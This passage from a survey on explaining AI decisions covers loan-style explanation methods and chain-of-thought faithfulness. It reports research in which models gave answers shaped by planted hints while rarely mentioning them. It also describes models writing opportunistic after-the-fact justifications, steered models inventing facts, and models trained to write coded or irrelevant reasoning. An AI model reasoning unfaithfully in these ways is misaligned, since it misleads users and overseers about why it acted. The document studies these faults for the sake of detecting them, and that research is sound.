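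The theorem concerns the hardest cases, which a lender might never encounter, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For one family of very simple models, they proved that the score would have the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether each method could identify if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if small changes to the feature affected the output much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing on both tests. LIME, which the theorem does not cover, did better on some simple tabular data, as did methods that measure how the output responds to a very small change. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

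In one study of clinical trials, researchers took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. They may have been right, but a score near zero does not show it. A high score can be just as misleading, as SHAP's high scores were for one of the welfare-benefit networks.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the model many times to test it. A lender who wants to know whether age affected a refusal can change the age in the file and run the network again. This is more reliable than a general-purpose score, but it shows only the effect of the recorded age. If the file also records how long the applicant has had a bank account, the network may still be estimating age from that.

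### Rationalisation or idealisation?

Some critics think that programs like LIME can never explain a network, however well engineers build them. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalisation objection and sets it out as follows:

1. The model used as an explanation does not compute the same function as the network.
2. It sometimes disagrees with the network.
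3. An explanation with both of these faults probably does not provide much understanding.
4. Such explanations therefore do not provide much understanding of the network.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because scientists learn a great deal from models with both faults. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its temperature as if the molecules did not interact. Real molecules do interact, but the law is still roughly accurate in a wide range of conditions. To explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours, biologists use a model in which the population is infinite and the bats reproduce asexually. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations.

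Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods can help in the same three ways. They make the model simple enough to understand. LIME also sets some factors to zero to show that they made no important difference. Finally, it leaves out some factors that did make a difference, so that people can concentrate on the ones they care about. For example, an applicant may want to know about small changes they could realistically make, and LIME ignores drastic ones.

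The last two uses are hard to combine in a letter to an applicant. Physicists know that molecules interact and roughly when they can ignore the interactions, but an applicant who sees a zero next to "age" cannot tell whether age had no effect or LIME left its effect out. If the applicant suspects discrimination, the omitted factor may be the one that matters most.

Fleisher's standard for loans is that if a lender justifies a refusal by saying the applicant's income was too low, low income must really have driven the decision. He admits that LIME and SHAP may identify different features as most important to the same output, and that successful uses of such methods may be rare at present. He has a good answer to the claim that an approximation can never explain anything, but an applicant still needs evidence that their particular explanation is accurate in the respects that matter to them.

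### The bait and switch

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, consider what would happen if an applicant acted on such an explanation. They imagine a law school that admits people based on their undergraduate grade average and score on the LSAT, an entrance test. They invent data for 150 students and fit two models to it. A simple linear rule makes nine mistakes, while a small neural network makes six because it can draw a curved boundary between accepted and rejected students.

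Babic and Cohen then approximated the curve with a straight line. The line almost matches the curve for typical applicants, who have an LSAT score of about 165, but is far from it at 175. A student with that score who relied on the line would think a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, when the network requires at least 3.4.

LIME would fit a new line for each applicant, so it might avoid this mistake. Babic and Cohen think this only creates another problem. They describe a person who ends a date by telling the man they don't date men under six feet, then starts a relationship with a man of 5′8″. The explanation fitted the first man's case, but it was not the real reason. They argue that a school that gives each rejected applicant a different formula has not told any of them how it makes decisions, and they call the algorithms that produce such explanations "insincere-by-design".

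The comparison is not entirely fair, because the person on the date stated a general rule and then broke it, whereas LIME's formula is only supposed to hold near one case. The rise in grade average needed to make up for a given drop in test score varies along a curved boundary, so two students can receive different formulas that are both accurate.

But students also need to know how far they can rely on the formula. Someone who plans to raise their LSAT score by ten points may move outside the region where the formula holds. A formula that holds only near one applicant also has too little scope to serve as an induced principle, even if it is faithful.

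Babic and Cohen prefer an interpretable model where one is suitable, and they accept that it may be less accurate. They want people to weigh that trade-off openly rather than use a black box and rely on an approximation to make up for its opacity.

### Explanations that scientists can check

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defends after-the-fact explanation methods in scientific research, where people often study a network to learn about something else. Lukas Klein and colleagues used AI to analyse images of pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes, then applied several explanation methods to see which parts of the images mattered. The best model focused on nerve structures and two less studied types of hormone-producing cell, rather than on the beta cells that most theories of the disease emphasise.

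The explanations also suggested that the clusters of hormone-producing cells were closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. Klein and colleagues measured the distances and found a statistically significant association after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. Oh uses the term "bounded factivity" for the idea that an explanation can be partly false and still useful, provided that people acknowledge its limits and test what it suggests.

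The diabetes study is a good example because the researchers could check the suggestion against the tissue, so the explanation might have led them to a true discovery even if it misdescribed the network. An applicant, however, wants to know what the network did with their file, which no measurement of the outside world can show. Oh limits the argument to scientific models that learn from labelled examples, and offers no way to measure how much inaccuracy is acceptable.

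Oh also notes that networks have one advantage over human experts, since researchers can examine a network's internal states. They can also run the same network again with one thing changed. Both techniques help researchers check what language models write about themselves.

### Planting a hint

Language models often write a chain of thought, a series of steps leading to an answer. The model computes each new word from the text so far, so these steps can influence the answer, whereas a report from LIME cannot. But the model may already be likely to give a particular answer before it writes the first step, in which case the steps could be a rationalisation even though they come before the answer.

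One way researchers check this is to ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of whether models' explanations match what they did. They biased questions towards certain answers, for example by making (A) the correct option in every sample question. Models often gave the favoured answer and wrote plausible reasoning that did not mention the bias.

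Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to deliberate at length before answering. The models revealed their use of the hints less than 20% of the time (cited in Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*). At that rate, a lender could not conclude that a model had ignored an applicant's age just because its reasoning never mentioned age. The test does not show that the reasons the models did write had no effect on their answers, since a hint may decide between answers that each have some support. The models tested are also much less capable than those available at the end of 2026.

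Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found a related fault without planting anything in the prompts. They asked models questions in pairs, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes leaned towards the same answer to both questions and justified it each time. Those justifications were opportunistic, because the reasons given for the first answer would have led to the opposite answer on the second question.

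### Removing or altering the reasoning

Another approach is to alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, paraphrased it, added mistakes to it or replaced it with filler. The changes affected the answers in some cases but not others, and some of the larger models gave answers that did not depend on their reasoning.

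The results of adding a mistake to a model's chain of thought can be hard to interpret. Cox and colleagues cite an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist about a capable model given a simple question and a chain of thought containing an error. The model can either follow the text and give a wrong answer it could have avoided, or give the right answer and make its reasoning unfaithful. Most users would prefer the right answer, so some unfaithfulness of this kind is a sign of competence.

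Cox and colleagues tried both removing and altering the models' written reasoning. They tested five small models, two from Google's Gemma 2 series and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models had to say whether a statement contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed logically, whether some behaviour was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. For each combination of model and task, the researchers took 50 correct answers and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the model changed at most 20% of its answers. In the larger of the two exceptions, the bigger Gemma model changed 52% of its answers about sport.

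Researchers also replaced the reasoning with a misleading version. Every model changed more than half of its answers to the questions about anachronisms, although the models had done about as well on these without reasoning as with it. A model may therefore follow a chain of thought that it doesn't need. A researcher who ran only one of the tests might conclude that the reasoning decided the answers, if it was replaced with misleading text, or that it had no effect, if it was replaced with an ellipsis.

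Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, measure the effect by how likely the model is to give its original answer. Their first test, called necessity, compares the probability of that answer with the reasoning (p) and without it (q):

necessity = (ln p − ln q) ÷ −(ln p + ln q)

If removing the reasoning lowers the probability of the model's answer from 0.9 to 0.1, necessity is about 0.91. If the probability stays at 0.9, necessity is 0, and the model didn't need the text. The second test paraphrases the reasoning to see whether the answer depends on its exact words instead of its meaning. The third replaces it with reasoning about an unrelated problem, since a model may use the extra computation that comes with writing more text and ignore what the text says.

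To check whether their tests could detect faults in a model's written reasoning, researchers trained versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think to have particular faults. One version wrote its reasoning in a code, another wrote about an unrelated problem, and a third wrote reasons for an answer already given in the prompt. Each test detected the fault it was meant to find, although some of the signals weakened as training went on.

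The third version was an easy case. Its prompt still contained the correct answer when the researchers removed the reasoning, so it did not need the reasoning to answer correctly. The experiments show that the tests can detect severe faults, but not how common such faults are in ordinary models, because Liu and colleagues deliberately created the ones they tested.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

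Cox and colleagues also looked for the answer inside the model before it had written any reasoning. They recorded its activations, the numbers that its layers produce, at the last point before the chain of thought began. They then averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and for those it answered "no", and subtracted one from the other:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result, w, is a direction in the space of possible activations. To predict the answer to a new question, the researchers measured how closely the model's activations pointed in that direction. They scored the predictions by AUC, on which guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The larger Gemma model gave these results:

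| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC for predicting the answer in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

On the first two tasks, the answer was almost perfectly predictable before the reasoning started, and the reasoning hardly changed the accuracy. The reasoning helped most with logical deduction, where the answer was hardest to predict. The other four models had even lower AUCs on that task, between 0.688 and 0.778.

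A prediction alone does not show that the model had decided, because the activations might contain information about the question that makes the answer likely without causing it. The researchers therefore added a multiple of w to the activations while the model wrote, to push it towards the opposite answer. This often worked, and worked better than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction.

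The pushed models sometimes invented facts to support the new answer. One had correctly answered a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, but after the push it changed its answer and wrote that he was a basketball player. In other cases a model stated correct facts and then drew a conclusion that did not follow. A reader could catch either error by checking the argument, but would not learn what had caused it.

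The push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have directly affected the choice of the last word. Cox and colleagues accept this and don't claim to have found how a model commits to an answer. They think w usually represents a general idea such as "impossible" or "implausible".

An explanation may be accurate even if the system settled on its answer first. A person who knows that Messi is a footballer can see at once that a sentence about his free throws is implausible, and if they then explain why, they may well give the real reason. An early answer makes rationalisation possible, but somebody still has to check whether the stated facts affected the answer.

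The models were also small, and their developers had not trained them to reason at length. When Cox and colleagues tried one reasoning model, they had some success predicting its answers but little success changing them. They still expect reasoning models to settle on some answers early, because working out a confident answer from scratch would waste computing time.

### Where the written reasoning does real work

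Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps. Liu and colleagues chose three of these for their experiments. One was to count the fewest swaps that would make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, another was to do arithmetic with dates, and the third was to find the largest connected area of 1s in a grid. These are the accuracies of a small model from the Qwen3 series:

| Task | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
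|---|---|---|
| Alternating string | 18% | 100% |
| Dates | 15% | 93% |
| Largest area | 18% | 92.5% |

The written steps clearly contributed to most of the correct answers. Liu and colleagues cite a warning from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that a chain of thought may be reliable only on tasks like these. Martin Tutek and colleagues made a model unlearn individual reasoning steps instead of deleting them from its text. This also changed the answer often, at about the same rate as adding mistakes to the reasoning, which suggests that the steps reflected information the model was using.

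Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning can be incomplete. A model might need to write out a calculation of an applicant's income and debts and still be influenced by the applicant's age, which it never mentions. Jacob Pfau and colleagues have shown that researchers can train a model to perform well with a row of meaningless dots in place of its reasoning. The model needs the dots because they give it space to compute, but a reader would learn nothing from them.

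Training can also reduce the influences that models fail to mention. James Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to resist flattery, accidental patterns in sample questions and reasoning towards a fixed answer. This makes a chain of thought more faithful because fewer unmentioned influences affect the answer. A lender should prefer a model trained to resist an improper influence, such as age, to one that openly admits using it. However, trainers can only target the influences they have thought of.

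Some loan decisions are probably more like date arithmetic and others more like spotting an anachronism, depending on the file. A model may have to work through several years of accounts in writing to calculate what someone can afford, but it could form a general impression of an applicant without writing anything. The lender can test whether the written reasoning matters by having the model decide the same applications with and without it. If the decisions hardly change, the lender should not assume that the reasoning produced them. The lender can then change one stated fact at a time, such as the size of a debt, and see whether the decision changes accordingly.

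## Whether principles can be extracted from a network and put back into it

To give a lender principles for future decisions, someone has to find rules that describe the network's decisions in general, decide which are worth keeping, and make the network follow those. Testing how the model reached one decision does not provide such principles. Researchers have made progress on extracting rules and on training networks to follow rules, but mostly in separate projects.

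### Growing a decision tree from a network

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, described a program called TREPAN that imitates a network with a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in an answer. Like LIME, TREPAN ignores the weights. It uses the network as an oracle, submitting real or invented cases and reading the outputs. It works as follows:

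1. It runs the training cases through the network and labels each one with the network's output, ignoring the recorded outcome.
2. It picks the branch where a further question would do most to bring the tree closer to the network.
3. It looks for the question that best separates the cases on that branch by the network's output. If fewer than 1,000 cases reach the branch, it invents more and asks the network about them.
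4. It stops dividing a branch once it is confident that the network gives nearly every case there the same output, and stops altogether when the tree has 15 questions.

Craven and Shavlik measured success by fidelity, the share of cases on which the tree and the network give the same output. Fidelity also determines which branch comes next:

priority = share of cases that reach the branch × (1 − fidelity on those cases)

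If 40% of loan applicants reach one branch and the tree disagrees with the network on 30% of them, the branch's priority is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If 10% of applicants reach another branch and the tree disagrees with the network on half of them, that branch's priority is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so TREPAN expands the first branch before the second.

Each question can combine several conditions. A question in a lender's tree might be whether at least two of these are true: the applicant's debts exceed a quarter of their income, they have missed a payment, and they have been in their job for less than a year. This keeps the tree small, because a tree with one condition per question would need several questions to make the same distinction.

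The invented cases solve a problem with ordinary tree-building programs, which have less and less data to work with as the branches divide. But TREPAN draws most features of an invented case separately, so for a lender's network it might invent a 20-year-old who has held the same job for 30 years. The network will classify this case, and the result will influence the tree even though no such person will ever apply.

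Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the recorded outcomes:

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
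| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. On protein-coding DNA they averaged 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5's trees. The networks had evidently found patterns that C4.5 missed in the same data and that a short tree could express.

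When a tree disagrees with its network, the tree is sometimes right. On promoters, the two disagreed on 14.3% of the test cases. The network was right 3 percentage points more often overall, so the tree was right in about two-fifths of the disagreements. All the disagreements count as failures if the tree is meant only to describe the network, but someone looking for an induced principle would want to examine them, since the network may be wrong in those cases.

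However, fidelity does not identify those cases, because it measures how closely the tree matches the network, not how closely it matches the law or the facts. It therefore does not answer Bench-Capon's doubt that anyone could tell whether an extracted rule was correct without already knowing the law.

### Why high fidelity can mislead

TREPAN needs features that mean something to people, such as age or debt. A language model that classifies text has no ready-made list of such features, so Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, translated a model's internal activity into words. They trained small language models to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and not spam, and recorded the words most closely associated with the activity in the middle layers. A film review might produce activity associated with "worse" even if the word did not appear in the review. They then gave a positive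 or negative weight to each of a few such words and added up the weights to predict the model's output.

Across six tasks, a rule based on a single word matched 76.7% of the models' decisions on average, and a rule based on 16 words matched 88.8%. Always guessing the more common output would have matched between 50% and 57.2%. Deleting the parts of a text that the rule treated as important also moved the model's score in the predicted direction more often than deleting random parts did, so the words correspond to something that influences the decision.

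But a rule can have high fidelity because it and the model are both usually right. Gao and colleagues' rules reproduced only 66.2% of the models' decisions in 281 cases that the models had got wrong. Refitting the weights to the correct answers instead of the models' outputs barely changed the overall fidelity, at 88.7%, or the share of errors reproduced, at 63.7%. The rules therefore seem to describe the task more than the peculiarities of a particular model. They are least reliable as explanations when the model is wrong, and a person who disputes a decision probably thinks it is wrong.

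Gao and colleagues also tried replacing the original model. They trained a much smaller one to report which of the 16 words applied to a text, then applied the fixed rule to its reports. Together, the small model and the rule matched the original model's decisions 91.1% of the time. When the small model was also trained to predict those decisions, agreement rose to 93.3%, but its reports did not become more accurate and instead shifted towards whatever would support the decision. A lender that replaced its network with readable rules could have the same problem if another model supplied the facts, because the facts could be slanted even if every decision followed the rules.

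### Extracting principles from choices

Companies often train chatbots on people's choices between two answers to the same question. The choices usually come without reasons, and nobody can read through tens of thousands of them and say what they have in common. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, set out to summarise them as a short list of principles, which they call a constitution. Formally, they look for the list that maximises

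agreement(original choices, choices made by following the list)

with at most n principles on it. Their method has five steps:

1. Show a language model one pair of answers and the choice someone made, and ask for principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". Repeat this for the other pairs.
2. Group principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. Keep one principle from each group.
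4. Apply each remaining principle to all the pairs. It may favour the first answer, favour the second or be irrelevant.
5. Discard principles that do not help to reproduce the choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. Rank the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions and keep the best n.

In the first step, the language model is in much the same position as the clerk who wrote "income too low". The fourth and fifth steps test whether its reasons hold for other choices, and this testing evidently contributed most to turning rationalisations into usable principles. When Findeis and colleagues left out these steps, performance fell on every dataset they tried, and the constitutions did no better than guessing on choices that a language model would normally disagree with.

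In the most informative experiment, the researchers reversed the choices so that the worse answer always counted as preferred. A language model that already shares most people's preferences cannot reproduce the reversed choices without help. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of them on its own and 66% with a constitution drawn from 65 other pairs. With 324 pairs, the figures were 34% and 61%. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so a correct principle may be of no use to a model that cannot apply it.

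A third or more of the choices remained unexplained, which Findeis and colleagues accept in exchange for a list that people can read. They also warn that several constitutions may fit the same choices equally well, a problem Goodman raised about rules in general, and that a good fit does not show that anyone followed the principles. This matters when they compare groups of people, because someone with an agenda could pick whichever well-fitting principle made a group look bad. In one comparison, people born in one region seemed to prefer concise answers, while the constitutions drawn from people born elsewhere often called for more detail.

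The method is more convincing as a way to find faults. In two of three large collections of choices, a preference for "overly lengthy" answers matched about 57% of the choices to which it applied. A preference for numbered lists matched more than 70% in two of the three. Nobody would deliberately put these preferences in a constitution, but a chatbot trained on the choices could learn them. As with the refusals of older loan applicants, someone still has to look at the principle and decide that it should be removed.

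### Extracting principles from a model's own behaviour

Inverse Constitutional AI mostly summarises what people chose. Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, applied a similar idea to what models do. Their program makes a small change to a prompt, such as adding, removing or replacing one concept, and records whether the model's behaviour changes. A language model then lists which kinds of change affect the behaviour and which do not. The program tests the list by using it to predict the results of other changes, and revises it when the predictions are wrong.

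Unlike the earlier method, this one gives evidence of what caused the behaviour as well as what accompanied it, because the researchers changed the prompts themselves. For example, adding irrelevant quantities to a mathematics problem often led GPT-5 to a wrong answer but had little effect on Google's Gemini 2.5 models. A list learned on some prompts also helped the program find effective changes to new prompts, with an average success rate 1.86 times as high as without a list.

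A lender could draw up a similar list for its own network. But an accurate list can include faults that nobody would want to put back into the network, such as "makes mistakes when a problem contains irrelevant quantities". Kalibhat and colleagues use their lists to steer models with better prompts, without retraining them.

Researchers can also ask a model for its rule directly. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), researchers had a language model learn categories from examples and state the rule it was using. The stated rules closely matched how it sorted the examples, and the researchers think the simplest explanation is that both came from the same internal representation. However, when the true rule needed an idea such as "every" or "some", the model often stated a long chain of simpler conditions that approximated it. A lender might likewise get a rule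 that matched its network's past decisions but was too convoluted for anyone to endorse.

### Turning a written principle into behaviour

If the lender has settled on a principle, a small network can learn it from corrected examples. Steging and colleagues taught networks a neglected condition this way, by retraining them on cases that isolated it. For language models, developers can start from the text of the principle.

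In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the best-known way of putting principles into a network. They took a model trained to help with any request and asked it for harmful advice. After it answered, they asked it to criticise its answer according to a principle and then rewrite it. For example, when asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommended an app, then pointed out that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and finally advised against it. The researchers repeated the process with principles drawn at random from a list and trained a model on the final versions.

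In a second stage, the new model wrote pairs of answers, and a language model chose the one from each pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained another model to predict these choices and used its predictions as rewards for further training. People who compared the results found the model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human judgments about harm. People's choices still determined what counted as helpful.

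Bai and colleagues hoped that a short list of principles would make the aims of training easier to understand than thousands of separate human judgments would. The list does help with this, but the finished model was trained on the answers that the principles produced, not on the principles themselves, so it has to infer the standard from examples, as a network trained on past loan decisions does.

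OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the text as well:

1. Insert the relevant part of a written safety policy into the prompt, and have a reasoning model think through a request and answer it.
2. Keep the examples that another model, which can also see the policy, rates highly.
3. Delete the policy from the prompts and train on what remains, so that the model has to recall the policy for itself.
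4. Give the model further rewards for answers that comply with the policy.

The company used this method on o1, an early reasoning model. Compared with GPT-4o and two competitors' models, o1 resisted more attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers, and also did well at answering harmless requests that sounded dangerous. But o1 was the only one of these models that could reason at length, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from training on the policy.

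More recent work often leaves the principles outside the weights. *Reflect* (2026) put a constitution in the prompt and then had the model criticise and revise its answer before anyone saw it. On one set of requests, a Claude model violated the principles in 47.3% of answers with only the constitution in its prompt, and in 13.3% after revision. The rate fell from 7.7% to 3.5% for a GPT model and from 4.0% to 2.9% for a Mistral model. Giving a model a principle is therefore not enough to make it comply, and how much revision helps varies widely between models.

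*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) builds this kind of checking into training. Each training request comes with a different constitution, chosen at random from principles that the researchers collected from people. The model therefore has to learn to apply whatever principles it receives instead of memorising one list, and an organisation could later give it new principles without retraining it.

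### Who writes the principles, and how much they settle

Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment test whether principles can be fed back into a network, but not whether they can be drawn from its decisions. Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way", and people at OpenAI wrote the company's policies. Neither group inferred its principles from a network's past decisions. The results show that training can make models follow a written standard more closely, but they are no evidence that anyone can find a good standard by studying what a network already does.

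*Statutory AI* (2026) takes its principles from existing laws instead, partly because principles written by private companies may neglect the social context. Legislatures have at least debated those laws, and courts have applied them to real disputes. But laws also leave much unspecified. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a model's behaviour can change substantially with the method of interpretation, even when the rule and the case stay the same. A principle such as "refuse applicants with excessive debts" would constrain a language model very little until someone defined "excessive".

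Developers can respond by writing more detailed rules or by relying on the model's judgment. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that Anthropic's latest constitution discusses this choice. Rules make behaviour easier to predict and check, while judgment works better in situations nobody foresaw. Jin, Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, propose teaching models from cases as well as written rules, which is closer to how a judge learns the law. But the more a developer relies on judgment, the harder it is to tell whether the model followed its principles in a particular case.

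Principles can also conflict. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten language models on dilemmas in medical ethics under four different constitutions. Scores for respecting patients' autonomy and for justice changed the most, while scores for acting in the patient's interest were already high and hardly changed. No constitution improved every score, so anyone who feeds a principle back into a model needs to check how it affects the others.

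### Training on reasons composed afterwards

Developers can feed rationalisations back into a model too, and some have done so deliberately. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wanted to teach a model to reason without paying people to write out the steps. They had questions with correct answers but no explanations, and repeated the following procedure:

1. Ask the model to reason through each question and answer it.
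2. Keep the reasoning that led to correct answers.
3. For each question it got wrong, give it the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads there.
4. Delete the hint, and train the original model on all the reasoning as if it had needed no help.

They called the third step "rationalization". It let the model learn from questions it could not yet solve, and made training faster and more effective. On a test of common sense, the finished model scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times its size trained to answer directly. After 16 rounds, it also added numbers of up to five digits with 89.5% accuracy, while a version trained without written steps reached 76.3%.

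Reasons composed afterwards can therefore make a model more accurate. This is not surprising in arithmetic, because working that reaches the right answer usually consists of correct steps, even if the answer was supplied in advance. But the procedure checks only the final answer, so on a question about a loan or a point of law, the model could learn from a bad argument for the correct result.

Deliberative alignment also deletes part of the prompt before training, in this case the policy. The model writes its reasoning with the policy in the prompt and then reaches an answer, whereas in the third step of STaR it is given the answer and writes reasoning to support it. Training on deliberative alignment's reasoning gives the model practice in applying a rule, while training on STaR's may give it practice in arguing for a conclusion.

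Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tried to measure how much such reasoning depends on the answer. Reverse chain-of-thought generation is the general name for giving a model a question and its answer and asking for the steps between them. The simplest measure counts distinctive words from the answer that appear in the reasoning. Another calculates how much easier the reasoning makes it to predict the answer. The third looks at the writing process itself:

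dependence = average of [H(next word without the answer) − H(next word with the answer)]

H is the model's uncertainty about the next word. If the model gives each of two words a probability of one half, H is 1 bit. If H falls to 0 when the model is shown the answer, that word contributes 1 bit to the average. A high average means that the answer was guiding the reasoning throughout, even if the text never mentions it.

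An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer. Peng and colleagues found that this made matters worse in one respect. On scales where lower scores mean less dependence, they got these results:

| Instructions | Shared words | Dependence while writing | Answer predictable from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
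| Write an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

They compare this to telling someone not to think of a white bear. To avoid giving the answer away, the model may have to keep track of it. Its reasoning then depends more on the answer while looking more independent to a reader, which makes rationalisation harder to detect.

The outline worked better. The model first lists steps such as "plan", "retrieve" and "infer", giving the purpose of each but no results, and then fills in the list. The outline reduces the dependence on the answer but doesn't remove it, because the answer remains visible throughout.

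Peng and colleagues also trained models on the different kinds of reasoning. One model had scored 70.0% on a difficult mathematics competition. It scored 33.3% after training on reasoning written with the answer in view, and 44.2% when trained instead with the best version of the outline method. They blame much of the drop on rationalisation, which teaches a model to write as if it already had the answer. But they acknowledge that the training questions included little mathematics of that difficulty, and that may have caused much of the drop. They did not report a competition score for the model after training on the same questions with reasoning written without the answer.

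That comparison, on a set of open-ended questions, showed a small difference. Models trained on ordinary reasoning scored 45.2, and those trained on reasoning written with the answer in view scored 44.0. The best version of the outline method reached 55.1. Evidently, reasoning written backwards from a known answer can be better training material than reasoning written forwards, provided that it does not rely too heavily on the answer. But these scores measure the quality of the answers, not whether the reasons determined them.

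### Attempts to close the loop

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025), in *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, came closest to running the whole procedure, from finding principles to training on them and starting again. A model answers a question, then sees a better answer and proposes a principle, such as "directness", that would improve its own. It uses the principle to rewrite its answer without looking at the better answer. The program keeps the rewrite whose wording is closest to the better answer, and discards the example if no rewrite is closer than the original. It can then group similar principles and keep one from each group. It trains the model to state a principle and use it to revise its answer, and the next round begins with the trained model.

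The researchers tried this on three models with seven or eight billion weights. They compared it with training on the improved answers alone, without the principles. These are the models' win rates on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges their answers against another model's, after four rounds:

| Model | Before training | Improved answers only | With principles | With grouped principles |
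|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 26.9% | 31.8% | 33.4% | 34.9% |
| Granite 3.1 | 30.2% | 35.6% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 30.4% | 37.8% | 40.2% | 39.9% |

The full method did best, and a shorter list of principles worked about as well as a long one. But training without any principles produced between two-thirds and three-quarters of the gain from training with ungrouped principles. The models learned mainly from seeing better answers, and stating a principle added 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points.

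Ramji and colleagues also had a judge compare each trained model's answers with its original ones, using the principle that the trained model had stated. These models won 67.6% to 73.4% of the comparisons. Models trained without principles won 62.1% to 68.4% when judged by the same principles, although they had never stated them. So most of the apparent obedience to a principle was general improvement, and only the remaining five or six percentage points suggest that stating the principle made a difference.

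With each round, the models proposed fewer new principles and reused more old ones, and the grouped lists shrank by about half. Two of the three models had stopped improving by the fourth round. This looks a little like the equilibrium in Rawls's method, except that in his method people also reconsider their judgments. Here only the principles and the model's answers changed. The better answers were fixed from the start, so the principles could not be used to correct them. Ramji and colleagues do recommend that people review the principles after each round.

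*MAC* (2026) uses a similar loop without changing any weights. One language model marks personal information in documents by following a list of rules. Another examines the first model's mistakes and adds, edits or removes rules. Anyone can read and edit the list, and changes take effect at once. But mistakes are identified by comparison with labels that people have already supplied, so this system also cannot check whether those labels are right.

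*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats a model's efforts to improve itself as a search for a coherent set of judgments, and links this search to reflective equilibrium. It gives theoretical and experimental reasons to think that more coherent judgments are more accurate. That is plausible when most of a model's initial judgments are right, because the mistakes will tend to conflict with the rest. But if a lender's staff had consistently refused older applicants, greater coherence would not correct the error, because the refusals would already agree with one another.

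None of these projects combined all the steps of drawing principles from a network's own past decisions, having people judge the cases that did not fit, retraining the network and checking that it followed the revised principles. Each step has worked reasonably well somewhere. Researchers have most often left out the step in which people revise their principles and judgments together, which is also the hardest to automate.

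### Following a principle or citing it

A model that has learned a principle may use it to produce an answer, or may produce the answer some other way and cite the principle afterwards. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a language model on a constitution, using documents about it, answers the model had written with it in view, and rewards for complying with it. They then tested how well the training held up. The constitution had rules about avoiding harm, being honest and not cheating on tests. It also included preferences for certain cheeses and for America, so that the researchers could easily see whether the training had worked.

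At first, the models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, which the original model rarely did. The researchers had written several versions of the constitution with different reasons for the same rules. When asked to explain its choices, each model gave the reason from its own version. One cited its constitution, and another cited benefits to America.

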